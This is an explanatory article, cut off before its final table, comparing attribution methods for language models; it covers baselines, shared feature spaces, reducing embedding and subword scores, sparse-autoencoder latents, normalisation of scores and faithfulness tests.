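# Comparing attribution methods for language models: shared features, common scales and what agreement shows

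## What does an attribution method compute?

An attribution method takes one output of a machine-learning model and gives each part of the input, or of the model's internal state, a number for how much it contributed to that output. Researchers call the parts features and the number an attribution score. In a language model, the features are most often tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits a text into before the model processes it. They can also be internal parts, such as attention heads or the latents of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active units out of thousands). People use attribution scores to trace a wrong answer to the word that caused it, to check whether a classifier relies on something it should ignore, and to choose parts of a network to study more closely. There are now dozens of methods, and two methods often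 give different scores for the same output.

### From tokens to one number

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a text-generating model computes its output. The model first looks up a vector, the embedding, for each token. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately; both add their results to the vector already there. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A text classifier differs mainly at the end, where it has one logit per class (such as positive or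 negative review) instead of one per vocabulary token.

Given the text "The capital of France is", a competent model assigns a high logit to "Paris". That logit can be the attribution target, the single number that the scores are meant to explain. The target could also be the probability of "Paris", or the difference between the logits of "Paris" and a rival token. In each case, the target is a function f of the input x, and xᵢ is the i-th feature.

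Dividing the target among features means writing it as a sum with one term per feature. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 12, and would have a logit of 2 if the input carried no information. There are then ten points to share out, and a method might give seven to "France", two to "capital" and one to the remaining words. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wrote down the general form:

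g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here each zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the feature's score, and φ₀ is the output with no features present. The sum is the method's simplified description of the network's computation. The network multiplies, rescales and cuts off values along the way, and does not produce its output by adding up these terms.

### Baseline and completeness

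A feature's presence only has meaning in comparison with its absence, and a network has no built-in way of leaving a feature out. The person running the method therefore has to supply a baseline, x′, which is an input that represents the features' absence. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) compare this to how people assign blame by imagining the situation without the cause. They use a black picture as the baseline for images and an all-zero embedding for text. No real token has that embedding, but they justify it on the ground that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero the limiting case of unimportance. Other options include padding tokens, mask tokens and the average embedding, and each can produce different scores.

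A method satisfies completeness if its scores add up to the output minus the baseline output:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

In the "Paris" case, completeness requires the scores to total ten. This is a useful check, because a shortfall means that some of the output is unexplained or that a numerical approximation was too coarse. But it constrains the individual scores only weakly, since giving all ten points to "The" would also satisfy it.

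### The main methods

The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the target with respect to a feature:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient measures how fast the target would change if the feature changed very slightly. Computing it takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network yields the gradient for every feature. A token's embedding has many dimensions, so the gradient for one token is a vector, and users commonly take the length of that vector as the token's score.

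Multiplying the slope by the feature's value turns a measure of sensitivity into an estimate of contribution:

gradient × inputᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a token, gradient × input is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. It assumes that the slope at the actual input stays the same back to zero, so the estimate goes wrong when the slope changes along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-feature example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient × input both give the feature a score of 0, even though it raised the output from 0 to 1.

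Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, as it should be. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness for any function smooth enough to integrate. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the right total, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system.

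Leave-one-out, also known as occlusion, does without slopes. The user deletes a feature or overwrites it with its baseline value, runs the model again and records the difference:

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

The leave-one-out score is the most direct, because it measures how the model's output actually changes when a feature is removed. It needs an extra run for every feature, so a long text takes many runs. It also tests each feature only with all the others in place. If two words carry the same information, removing either one may barely change the output, and both will then score near zero.

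The Shapley value deals with that by testing each feature in every possible company. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, and |S| is the number of features in that set. The factorials weight the sets so that the Shapley value is the average change in the output when feature i is added, with features added one at a time in random order. The scores are always complete. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation because n features have 2ⁿ subsets. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the practical limit for exact calculation at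 around 20 features. Beyond that, software uses a sample of subsets. SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's name for their family of such scores.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also removes features in many combinations, and then fits a straight-line model to the results. For text, the procedure deletes random sets of words, runs the model on each altered text z, and looks for the linear function g that minimises

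Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is the list of ones and zeros recording which words remain, and the weight π(z) shrinks as the altered text gets further from the original. The coefficients of g are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words that may receive a score other than zero, to keep the result readable. LIME is closer to the Shapley value than it looks: Lundberg and Lee proved that with no cap and one particular choice of weights, the same regression returns Shapley values exactly.

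Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP passes the target score back through the network one layer at a time. It splits each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same or nearly so. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) added rules for the softmax and the matrix products inside attention, which the standard rules handle badly.

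Attention weights are the proportions in which an attention head mixes information from different tokens. The model already computes them, so using them takes no extra computation. But they are the same whichever output token one wants to explain, and they leave out the content being mixed and the feedforward layers.

### A case where the methods coincide

Take a model with three features and no complications:

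f = 2a − b + 0.5c

Let a, b and c all equal 1, and let the baseline be zero for each. The output is 1.5 and the baseline output is 0.

The slopes are 2, −1 and 0.5, and multiplying them by inputs of 1 leaves them unchanged, so gradient × input gives (2, −1, 0.5). For leave-one-out, setting a to zero lowers the output from 1.5 to −0.5, a difference of 2. Setting b to zero raises it to 2.5, a difference of −1, and setting c to zero lowers it to 1, a difference of 0.5. Integrated Gradients averages slopes that are constant along the line, so it gives the same values. For the Shapley value, adding a raises the output by 2 whether or not b and c are already present, so the average for a is also 2. All four methods return (2, −1, 0.5), which sums to 1.5 as completeness requires. LRP gives the same result. LIME also gives these coefficients if the number of features isn't capped, because a linear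 fit to a linear function leaves no error.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved a general version of this for gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, a common form of LRP, single-feature occlusion and a related method called DeepLIFT. On a linear model they are all equivalent, and the scores of any group of features add up to the effect of removing that whole group. On a non-linear model, none of them can achieve this for groups of every size, because they produce too few scores. For example, three features can be present or absent in eight combinations, which may have eight unrelated outputs, but a method gives only three scores.

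In the example, every input equals 1, so the plain gradient also gives (2, −1, 0.5), even though it measures something else. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts future capital from two investments, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient shows where to put the next dollar, and it favours the second investment by almost ten to one. But if x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, the first investment supplies $105,000 of the total and the second only $10,000, so gradient × input ranks the first higher. The original example also uses the same baseline for every method. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models measures each feature from its average in the data, so if a averaged 1, its score would be 0 instead of 2. So even on a linear model, the methods agree only if they use the same baseline.

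Part of the agreement seen in linear models extends to additive models, where the output is a sum of separate functions of single features and those functions may be curved. With a common baseline, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value still match, because each feature's effect doesn't depend on the values of the others. These three methods can differ only where features interact, as they do when a model multiplies one by another. Gradient × input can differ from them whenever a function is curved, even without interactions. For f = a² at a = 1, with a baseline of 0, it gives 2, while the other three give 1, the actual change in the output.

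Some trained networks come close to the linear case. When Ancona and colleagues tested a very shallow network that classifies film reviews by sentiment, the methods gave almost the same results, which suggests that each word's contribution depended little on context. A transformer language model is further from linear because its attention heads multiply functions of different tokens in every layer.

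### Faithfulness, plausibility and the problem of choice

When attribution methods give different scores, we need a way to judge which scores are better. Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the model's output depends on, while plausibility is how well they match what people consider important. Ground truth would be independent knowledge of which features the output depends on, and we could check the scores against it.

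Attribution scores can reflect a model's behaviour accurately and still look absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The training data suggest that the fault lay with the classifier. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so a model could do well by relying on it. A reader who judged the scores by plausibility would have blamed LIME instead. Ancona and colleagues warn that people who judge methods by eye tend to favour the one that matches their expectations, even where another follows the network's behaviour more closely.

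Trying several attribution methods on the same output is easy. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes introduce Inseq, a software library that runs gradient, perturbation and attention methods through a single command, with the method's name as a setting. The notes advise students to use several methods and report how far they agree, because "high agreement increases confidence". That advice doesn't cover what to do when Integrated Gradients ranks one word highest and LIME ranks another. The model's developers seldom know which word the output really depended on, which is usually why they wanted an attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an empirical test to settle such cases, but reported that every test they could think of failed to distinguish between faults in the method, odd behaviour in the model, and side effects of feeding the model altered inputs.

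## When do two methods score the same features?

Suppose Integrated Gradients ranks "France" highest in "The capital of France is", while LIME ranks "capital" highest. These rankings conflict only if both methods scored the same words in the same stretch of text, for the same output (the attribution target), and represented an absent word in the same way (the baseline). A comparison therefore needs a shared feature space, meaning one list of features, defined identically for every method, that each method scores.

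### Target, baseline and positions

Inseq, the library that runs many methods through one command, has separate settings for the function of the output to explain, the range of positions to cover, and whether tokens the model has already generated receive scores. If the user doesn't pick a function, Inseq uses the model's default. Two people can therefore run Integrated Gradients on the same text and explain different numbers without noticing.

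Even a small change of target can reorder the features. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, had a model answer 120 questions and applied Integrated Gradients to each generated token with three targets: the token's logit, probability and log-probability. Nguyen then compared the rankings of the prompt's tokens by their Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between probability and log-probability.

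That last figure looks odd, since a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together. Their slopes differ by a factor of p, the probability itself:

∂p/∂xᵢ = p · ∂(log p)/∂xᵢ

At any single point, p is the same for every feature, so the plain gradient ranks features identically for both targets. But Integrated Gradients averages over a path along which p changes, so when the target is the probability, points where the model gives the token a high probability count for more. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) reports a matching pattern in text classifiers, where switching from logits to probabilities changed the results of Integrated Gradients but made little difference to the other gradient methods.

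The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of target. Bastings and colleagues planted special tokens in training texts so that these tokens alone determined the label. They then trained classifiers on the texts and checked how often each method ranked the planted tokens at the top. One classifier used BERT, a 2018 language model. When it classified film reviews with one planted token, Integrated Gradients ranked that token first 59% of the time with an all-zero baseline, 99% with the mask token as baseline, and 28% with the padding token.

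A model's input also contains tokens that the user never typed, such as a marker for the start of the text and the fixed wording of a chat template. In Nguyen's experiment, template tokens received 36% of the total absolute score. LIME, as Bastings and colleagues ran it, never removes the start and end markers, so it can't score them. Anyone comparing it with a gradient method should drop those markers from both sets of scores.

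### From embedding dimensions to tokens

LIME and leave-one-out give one number per token. Gradient methods give one number per embedding dimension, so a single token may have hundreds or thousands of them, and the user has to reduce these to one. The common choices are the sum, the mean, the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) and the L2 norm (the vector's length). They can rank the same two tokens in opposite orders:

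| Reduction | Token A, with scores (3, −3) | Token B, with scores (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| L1 norm | 6 | 2 |
| L2 norm | √18 ≈ 4.24 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The right way to reduce dimension scores to one token score depends on what they measure. In gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, each score is a contribution to the target. Contributions of 3 and −3 cancel, so the sum gives the token's net contribution. Summing also preserves completeness, while taking a norm does not. The mean divides every sum by the same number of dimensions, so it keeps the ranking of tokens but changes the total.

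With the plain gradient, the dimension scores are slopes. Their sum is the slope of the target when every dimension increases by the same amount, which is an arbitrary direction. The L2 norm is the slope in the steepest direction, so it measures how sensitive the target is to the token's embedding as a whole. In the tests on BERT, the plain gradient found 87% to 100% of the planted tokens with the L1 or L2 norm, depending on the dataset and pattern, but only 34% to 46% with the mean.

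The evidence is less clear for contributions. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, gave multilingual models English sentences and their translations, and correlated the scores of matching words. For gradient × input, the average correlation was 0.06 using the mean and 0.72 using the L2 norm. For Integrated Gradients, it was 0.19 and 0.61. The mean did much worse, even though it is the reduction that makes arithmetical sense for contributions. But scores do well on this test if they stay stable under translation, and the L2 norm, which is a vector's length, could be stable for reasons that have little to do with the model's answer. It also can't distinguish a word that supports the answer from one that counts against it.

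Two methods can seem to disagree more than they do when only one of them keeps the sign of a feature's effect. Bastings and colleagues show a film-review sentence in which "eastwood" has the highest score under the L2 norm of the gradient and the lowest under both gradient × input and LIME. A word with a strong negative effect could produce this result, because the norm reflects the size of the effect without the sign that the other two methods keep.

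### From tokens to words

A tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, might break "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". A gradient method then gives three scores, while LIME usually deletes whole words and gives one score for the word. If the three scores are contributions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, adding them gives the word 0.8 and leaves the total for the text unchanged. Averaging them would lower the word's score just because the tokeniser split it.

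Adding the scores of a word's pieces works less well for methods that remove features. If the model can recognise the word from either "believ" or "able", the pieces are redundant and both get low leave-one-out scores. Their sum is then low too, even though deleting the whole word may change the output a lot. It is better to treat the word as one feature from the start and delete all its pieces together. The same applies to the Shapley value and to longer spans, such as names and phrases.

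Comparing scores across languages or models takes more work because the tokens don't match. Zaman and Belinkov used software that pairs up words in translated sentences, and added the scores when several words matched one. For example, they added the scores of "20" and "Uhr" in a German translation to compare with the score of "8pm".

*ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes 239 language models by how their answers to 1,200 multiple-choice questions depend on the words in the questions. The models have different tokenisers, so ABLE converts token scores to word scores. It first uses gradient × input to score each question token's contribution to the log-probability of each answer option. It then divides each token's score evenly among its characters and adds up the character scores in each word, counting a space as part of the word before it. For example, if a tokeniser treats "of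 the" as a single token with a score of 0.6, each of the six characters gets 0.1, so "of" and its space get 0.3 and "the" gets 0.3. Every model ends up with scores for the same words and the same answer options.

Wang and colleagues used these scores to predict whether two models had a documented relationship, such as one being a fine-tuned version of the other. Their accuracy averaged 87%, against 82% for the best alternative, but only a fifth of the 135 pairs were kept for testing, so the gap is within sampling error. The alignment treats each character of a token as contributing equally, which may not be true, and splits text at spaces, which suits English better than computer code or languages written without spaces. ABLE keeps the attribution method fixed and varies the model, but the same alignment could also be used to compare methods.

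### Latents as a shared list

Inside a model, attention heads and neurons form a ready-made list of features, because the architecture fixes them. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, however, so researchers often use the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activation vector h at one layer and position as

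h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ + b + ε

Each latent i has a fixed direction vᵢ, and aᵢ is how active the latent is at this position. The vector b is a constant offset, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Training rewards a small error and few active latents. The main public autoencoders studied in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) have 32,768 latents and keep at most 16 active at each position.

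Two attribution methods share a feature space only if they use the same trained autoencoder at the same layer. Latent number 4,812 in one autoencoder doesn't mean the same thing as latent number 4,812 in another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the person interpreting the model learns these features from data, so they depend on the training procedure. Li tried to transfer graphs of how latents affect one another between autoencoders trained from different random seeds, and much of each graph was lost when each autoencoder kept only its own active latents.

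That space should also include the error term. Suppose the activation is (4, 3) and two latents reproduce it as (4, 2), which leaves an error of (0, 1). Let the target be the first number plus twice the second, so it equals 10. With a baseline of zero, the latents contribute 4 each and the error contributes 2. If only the latents receive scores, the total is 8 instead of 10, and the user can't tell whether the attribution method or the autoencoder caused the gap.

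In real models the gap can be much larger. Marks and colleagues found that errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in a small model's activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured 6% to 53%, depending on the layer, in the larger Gemma-2-2B. Marks and colleagues score the errors alongside the latents. When they removed the errors from the residual stream (the running vector to which every layer adds its results), the model's performance on a grammar task fell sharply. Li and Subramani instead hold the errors at their original values, which keeps the model's output intact but leaves the errors without scores. Either treatment can work if every method in the comparison uses the same one.

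The list should also include latents that are inactive on the original prompt, because they can receive a nonzero score when the baseline is an altered prompt that activates them. Li and Subramani used such a baseline, an altered prompt with a different answer. Of their 425,984 latents across 26 layers, only about 10,700 to 31,100 received a nonzero score on any one example, because the rest had the same activation on both prompts. With an all-zero baseline, any latent inactive on the original prompt would score zero.

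Sometimes a researcher wants to know which words activated the important latents. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, applied six attribution methods to the latents at one layer of a model that classifies Alzheimer's disease. They carry scores back to the input with the chain rule:

Φₖ = Σ ψᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂xₖ

Here ψᵢ is the score of latent i, xₖ is one dimension of a token's embedding, and the sum runs over all latents. If the target rises by 2 for each unit of one latent and falls by 1 for each unit of another, their slopes are 2 and −1. If a tiny increase in xₖ raises the first latent by half as much and the second by the same amount, the result is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0. The two effects cancel, even though xₖ influences both latents.

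When each ψᵢ is a slope, as in this example, the formula gives the slope of the target along the routes that pass through the latents. With other kinds of scores, it instead measures how strongly the token affects the high-scoring latents. The formula also leaves out any influence that passes through the reconstruction error. The graphs of a model's computation in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) have a similar limit, because their error terms can affect later features but have no incoming links from the prompt's tokens. Token scores obtained through latents may therefore differ from token scores computed directly, even when the same method produced both.

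### When outputs are also inputs

A classifier reads a text and gives one answer. A text-generating model chooses each new token after reading the ones it has already generated, so those tokens are both outputs and inputs. Nguyen argues that the question "which tokens explain the output?" therefore has several meanings, and that a score has no fixed interpretation until the user picks one.

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." To explain "noir", a user might score everything that came before it. "Le chien est" then gets a large share of the attribution, because those words help predict what comes next. If the user leaves the French words in place but scores only the English prompt, "black" gets the highest score. The user could also explain the whole French sentence by summing its tokens' log-probabilities and again scoring only the prompt.

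What Nguyen calls an attribution contract states which number the scores explain, what stays fixed, which output is the subject, how the model generates it, and which features may receive a score. Leaving it unstated can lead to what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarising a document, and the scores for the invented word fall mostly on the preceding words of the summary. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the document played no part, because the scores only show what made the word likely given everything written so far. To find the document's part, the user has to hold the summary fixed and score only the document.

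In Nguyen's test on 120 questions, the tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the total score and the question only 25%. Deleting the generated tokens from the list afterwards doesn't remove their effect on the prompt's scores. When Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients again with the generated tokens held at their real values, the new ranking of the prompt's tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one, and almost half of the top five changed. In the first run, the generated tokens had moved from the baseline to their real values together with the prompt. Holding them fixed in the second run changed the slopes for the prompt as well.

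Attribution methods can also hold decisions inside the model fixed or leave them free. The model in this test is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. When the model chose these subnetworks afresh at each of 200 points along the path, the median gap between the scores' sum and the output change it should have equalled was 47%. With the original choices frozen, the gap was 17%. Switching subnetworks makes the output jump, which slopes along the path don't capture. Scores that fail completeness can still rank tokens usefully. For 91% of the outputs tested, deleting tokens in the order of their scores had more effect than deleting them in random order.

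Nguyen concludes that researchers should evaluate a method and its contract together. For example, ContextCite scores parts of the context for their effect on a whole response, while users of Inseq typically explain one token at a time and include the generated text among the features. The two tools can therefore give different scores without either being wrong. Nguyen makes a strong case for stating the contract, but the percentages come from one method applied to short factual answers, and the balance between prompt and generated text may well differ in long documents. The framework also leaves users to decide which contract suits their purpose.

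### A test for comparability

Two methods score the same features if each could, in principle, return a score for every feature on the list, for the same target. A score of zero counts, so a LIME explanation limited to ten words meets this condition, as does a method that gives many latents a score of zero. LIME doesn't meet it if the list includes a start marker that LIME never removes, because the marker gets no score. LIME could score latents by switching off random sets of them, though this might take an impractical number of runs.

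Attention weights can cover every token, but they aren't computed for a particular target output. Inseq warns users that such methods are "output agnostic" and that choosing a different function to explain won't change their results. A researcher can still correlate attention weights with Integrated Gradients scores for "Paris", but a low correlation wouldn't show that the two methods disagree about why the model chose "Paris".

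## How are scores from different methods put on a common scale?

Two methods can give the same tokens scores of very different sizes, even for the same target. Integrated Gradients scores for a logit might add up to ten, while attention weights over the same text add up to one and the lengths of gradient vectors have no fixed total. Anyone who wants to average such scores, or use them in a test that requires values between 0 and 1, first has to normalise them, which means transforming them onto a common scale. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that many evaluation measures need scores in a fixed range or assume that scores are comparable. The choice of transformation matters because each one discards some of the information in the scores.

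### What each transformation keeps

Suppose a method gives four tokens the scores (0.8, −0.6, 0.1, 0.1). The first token raised the target, the second lowered it by almost as much, and the other two raised it slightly. If the method satisfies completeness, the target is 0.4 higher than at the baseline. In the table, sᵢ is the score of token i and abs(sᵢ) is its absolute value.

| Transformation | Formula | Result | Keeps | Loses |
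|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the sum of absolute values | sᵢ / Σ abs(sⱼ) | (0.50, −0.38, 0.06, 0.06) | Sign, zero, ratios | Completeness |
| L2 scaling | sᵢ / √(Σ sⱼ²) | (0.79, −0.59, 0.10, 0.10) | Sign, zero, ratios | Completeness |
| Min-max | (sᵢ − min) / (max − min) | (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | Order, relative gaps | Sign, zero, ratios, completeness |
| Z-score | (sᵢ − mean) / standard deviation | (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) | Order, relative gaps | Sign, zero, ratios, completeness |
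| Absolute value | abs(sᵢ) | (0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) | Zero, ratios of size | Sign, completeness |
| Discarding negatives | max(0, sᵢ) | (0.8, 0, 0.1, 0.1) | Ratios among positive scores | All negative scores, completeness |
| Softmax | exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ) | (0.45, 0.11, 0.22, 0.22) | Order | Sign, zero, ratios, completeness |
| Ranks | Position from the highest | (1, 4, 2.5, 2.5) | Order | Everything else |

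Dividing every score by the same positive number loses the least information. The scores no longer add up to the change in the target, but anyone who records the divisor (1.6 for the sum of absolute values) can recover the total. Dividing by the sum of absolute values and dividing by the L2 norm treat long texts differently. If ten tokens have equal scores, the first gives each token 0.1 and the second gives each 0.32.

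*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) recommends a variant of L2 scaling that divides scores by their root mean square, √(Σ sⱼ² / n), so that the average squared score is 1 for any number of features n. The more familiar z-score measures distance from the mean instead of from zero. This can mislead for methods such as gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, where zero means no contribution but the mean has no particular meaning. In the example, the mean is 0.1, so the last two tokens have z-scores of exactly zero, although both raised the target. The first two tokens have z-scores of equal size, although one contributed 0.8 and the other −0.6.

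Min-max scaling does worse with signed scores. The second token had the second-largest effect, but it gets 0 and looks like the least important of the four, while a token with no effect would get 0.43. Taking absolute values first avoids this, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on image classifiers, treats every set of scores this way before evaluating it. In the example, this gives about (1, 0.71, 0, 0). The second token now looks important, but a reader can't tell that it counted against the output, and the two tokens that contributed 0.1 seem to have contributed nothing.

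Another option is to divide by the largest absolute score, which gives (1, −0.75, 0.125, 0.125) and keeps zero in place, but makes every result depend on one extreme value. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* points out that the maximum of a sample from a normal distribution keeps growing as the sample gets larger. A long prompt may therefore have a larger top score than a short one just because it has more tokens, which shrinks all its other scaled scores. *AttributionLab* (2023) divides positive scores by the largest positive score and negative scores by the size of the most negative one. In the example this gives (1, −1, 0.125, 0.125), so −0.6 looks as strong as 0.8.

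A different weakness of softmax is that its result depends on the units of the original scores. Multiplying the four scores by ten raises the first token's share from 0.45 to 0.998, and dividing them by 100 brings all four shares close to 0.25. Neither change would affect the results of the other transformations that fix a scale.

### Positive and negative scores

Whether to keep a score's sign depends partly on the method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) planted hidden triggers in image classifiers and checked how well attribution methods located them. All three gradient-based methods did better with absolute values on every dataset. This makes sense for a plain gradient, whose sign only shows whether the target would rise or fall if a pixel became brighter. The sign of a contribution score is worth keeping because it shows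 whether the pixel supports the prediction.

Discarding negative scores suits someone who only wants to know which tokens supported an answer, but it can make a comparison between methods meaningless. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) give an example in *ferret*, a software library for comparing attribution methods. A sentiment classifier read "Great movie for a great nap!" For the "positive" class, the plain gradient gave every token a positive score, while one version of Integrated Gradients gave every token a negative score. Both gave "nap" the score furthest from zero, 0.23 for the gradient and −0.24 for Integrated Gradients. The library removes tokens in order of their scores and records how far the model's probability falls, a measure called comprehensiveness. Because it first filters out tokens with negative scores, it had none to remove for Integrated Gradients, whose comprehensiveness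 was therefore 0.00, against 0.34 for the gradient. If the library had used absolute values, it would have removed "nap" first for both methods.

A scientific conclusion can also depend on the transformation. In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) used CLIP, a family of models that score how well a text matches an image, to try to reproduce a finding about people. When people hear "the boy will eat", they look at the cake in a picture before anyone has mentioned cake, but they don't when they hear "the boy will move". Shankar and colleagues divided CLIP's match score among the regions of 18 pictures and tested whether the object that fitted the verb gained more attribution after a verb like "eat" than after one like "move".

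None of the four CLIP models showed a significant effect with the raw scores, but all four did when negative scores were discarded. Three did when the scores were shifted so that the lowest became zero, and two did when softmax was applied. Shankar and colleagues conclude that negative scores are unreliable or at least uninformative for this task. But they preferred discarding negative scores because it worked best on the same 18 pictures, which makes the agreement of all four models weaker evidence than it seems. They also rescaled the remaining scores to add up to one, so part of the improvement may have come from stopping a few pictures with very large scores from dominating the average.

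### From one input to many

Dividing one method's scores for one input by a positive number doesn't change their order, so that input's rank correlation with another method stays the same. The division can still affect results that combine scores from several inputs.

Suppose two methods each score two texts of two tokens. The first method gives (10, 11) for text A and (1, 2) for text B, and the second gives (11, 10) and (2, 1). The methods rank the tokens in opposite orders in both texts, so their Spearman correlation is −1 in each. If we pool the four tokens into one list, the correlation is 0.6, because both methods give larger scores in text A. If we divide each method's scores for each text by their sum before pooling, the correlation is −1.

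Dividing each score by its text's total absolute score can also change which word has the higher average. Suppose "not" scores 2 in a text where the absolute scores add up to 10, and 0.5 in a text where they add up to 1. In the same two texts, "very" scores 3 and 0.1. The raw averages are 1.25 for "not" and 1.55 for "very", so "very" ranks higher. As shares of each text's total, the averages are 0.35 and 0.2, so "not" ranks higher.

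However, scaling each input separately can remove real differences in the size of scores between inputs. There is more to explain when a text moves a logit by ten points than when it moves it by one. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) warns that dividing each image's scores by their own maximum makes the top pixels of all images look equally important, even when their scores differ drastically. It recommends a single divisor for all of a method's explanations, set at the 99th percentile of the scores to limit the influence of outliers. Using one such divisor per method gives the methods similar scales and keeps the differences between inputs. Separate scaling is better for comparing how each method distributes its scores within a text.

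### Tests that depend on the size of the scores

Scale can also distort tests of faithfulness. Sufficiency, the counterpart of comprehensiveness, measures how well the output is preserved when the user keeps only the highest-scoring tokens. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, objected that these tests ignore how large the scores are. Two methods that choose the same top tokens get the same result, even if one gives those tokens equal scores and the other does not.

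Soft versions of the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests set a random part of each token's embedding to zero, using the token's score as a probability. The score is the probability of keeping each number in the embedding for soft sufficiency, and of dropping it for soft comprehensiveness. In tests on four classification datasets, real attribution scores were rated above random ones 53% of the time with soft comprehensiveness and 39% with the ordinary version, and 46% of the time with soft sufficiency and 35% with the ordinary version. The soft tests were better than the ordinary ones, but only about as good as chance at telling real scores from random ones.

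In *ReAGent* (2024), Zhao and Shan adapted both tests to text-generating models:

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

Soft-NC = D_drop / D₀

Each D is the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. D_keep comes from the test that keeps tokens according to their scores, D_drop from the one that drops them, and D₀ from an input in which every embedding is zero. Higher values are better on both tests.

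Soft-NS uses each token's score as the probability of keeping it, so the expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores. With scores of (0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1), Soft-NS keeps 1.6 of the four tokens on average. Halving all the scores reduces this to 0.8, although the tokens' relative importance is the same. If a user normalises the scores to add up to one, Soft-NS keeps one token on average, however long the text is. Larger scores help on both tests because Soft-NS keeps more of the text, so the output tends to change less, while Soft-NC removes more of it, so the output tends to change more.

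*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) measures how much this matters. It compares established methods with random scores and with the paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention-based token weights. Value Zeroing, one of the established methods, blanks out a token's internal representation and measures the effect. The table gives the results for film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column comes from a corrected test in which every method keeps the same expected share of the text.

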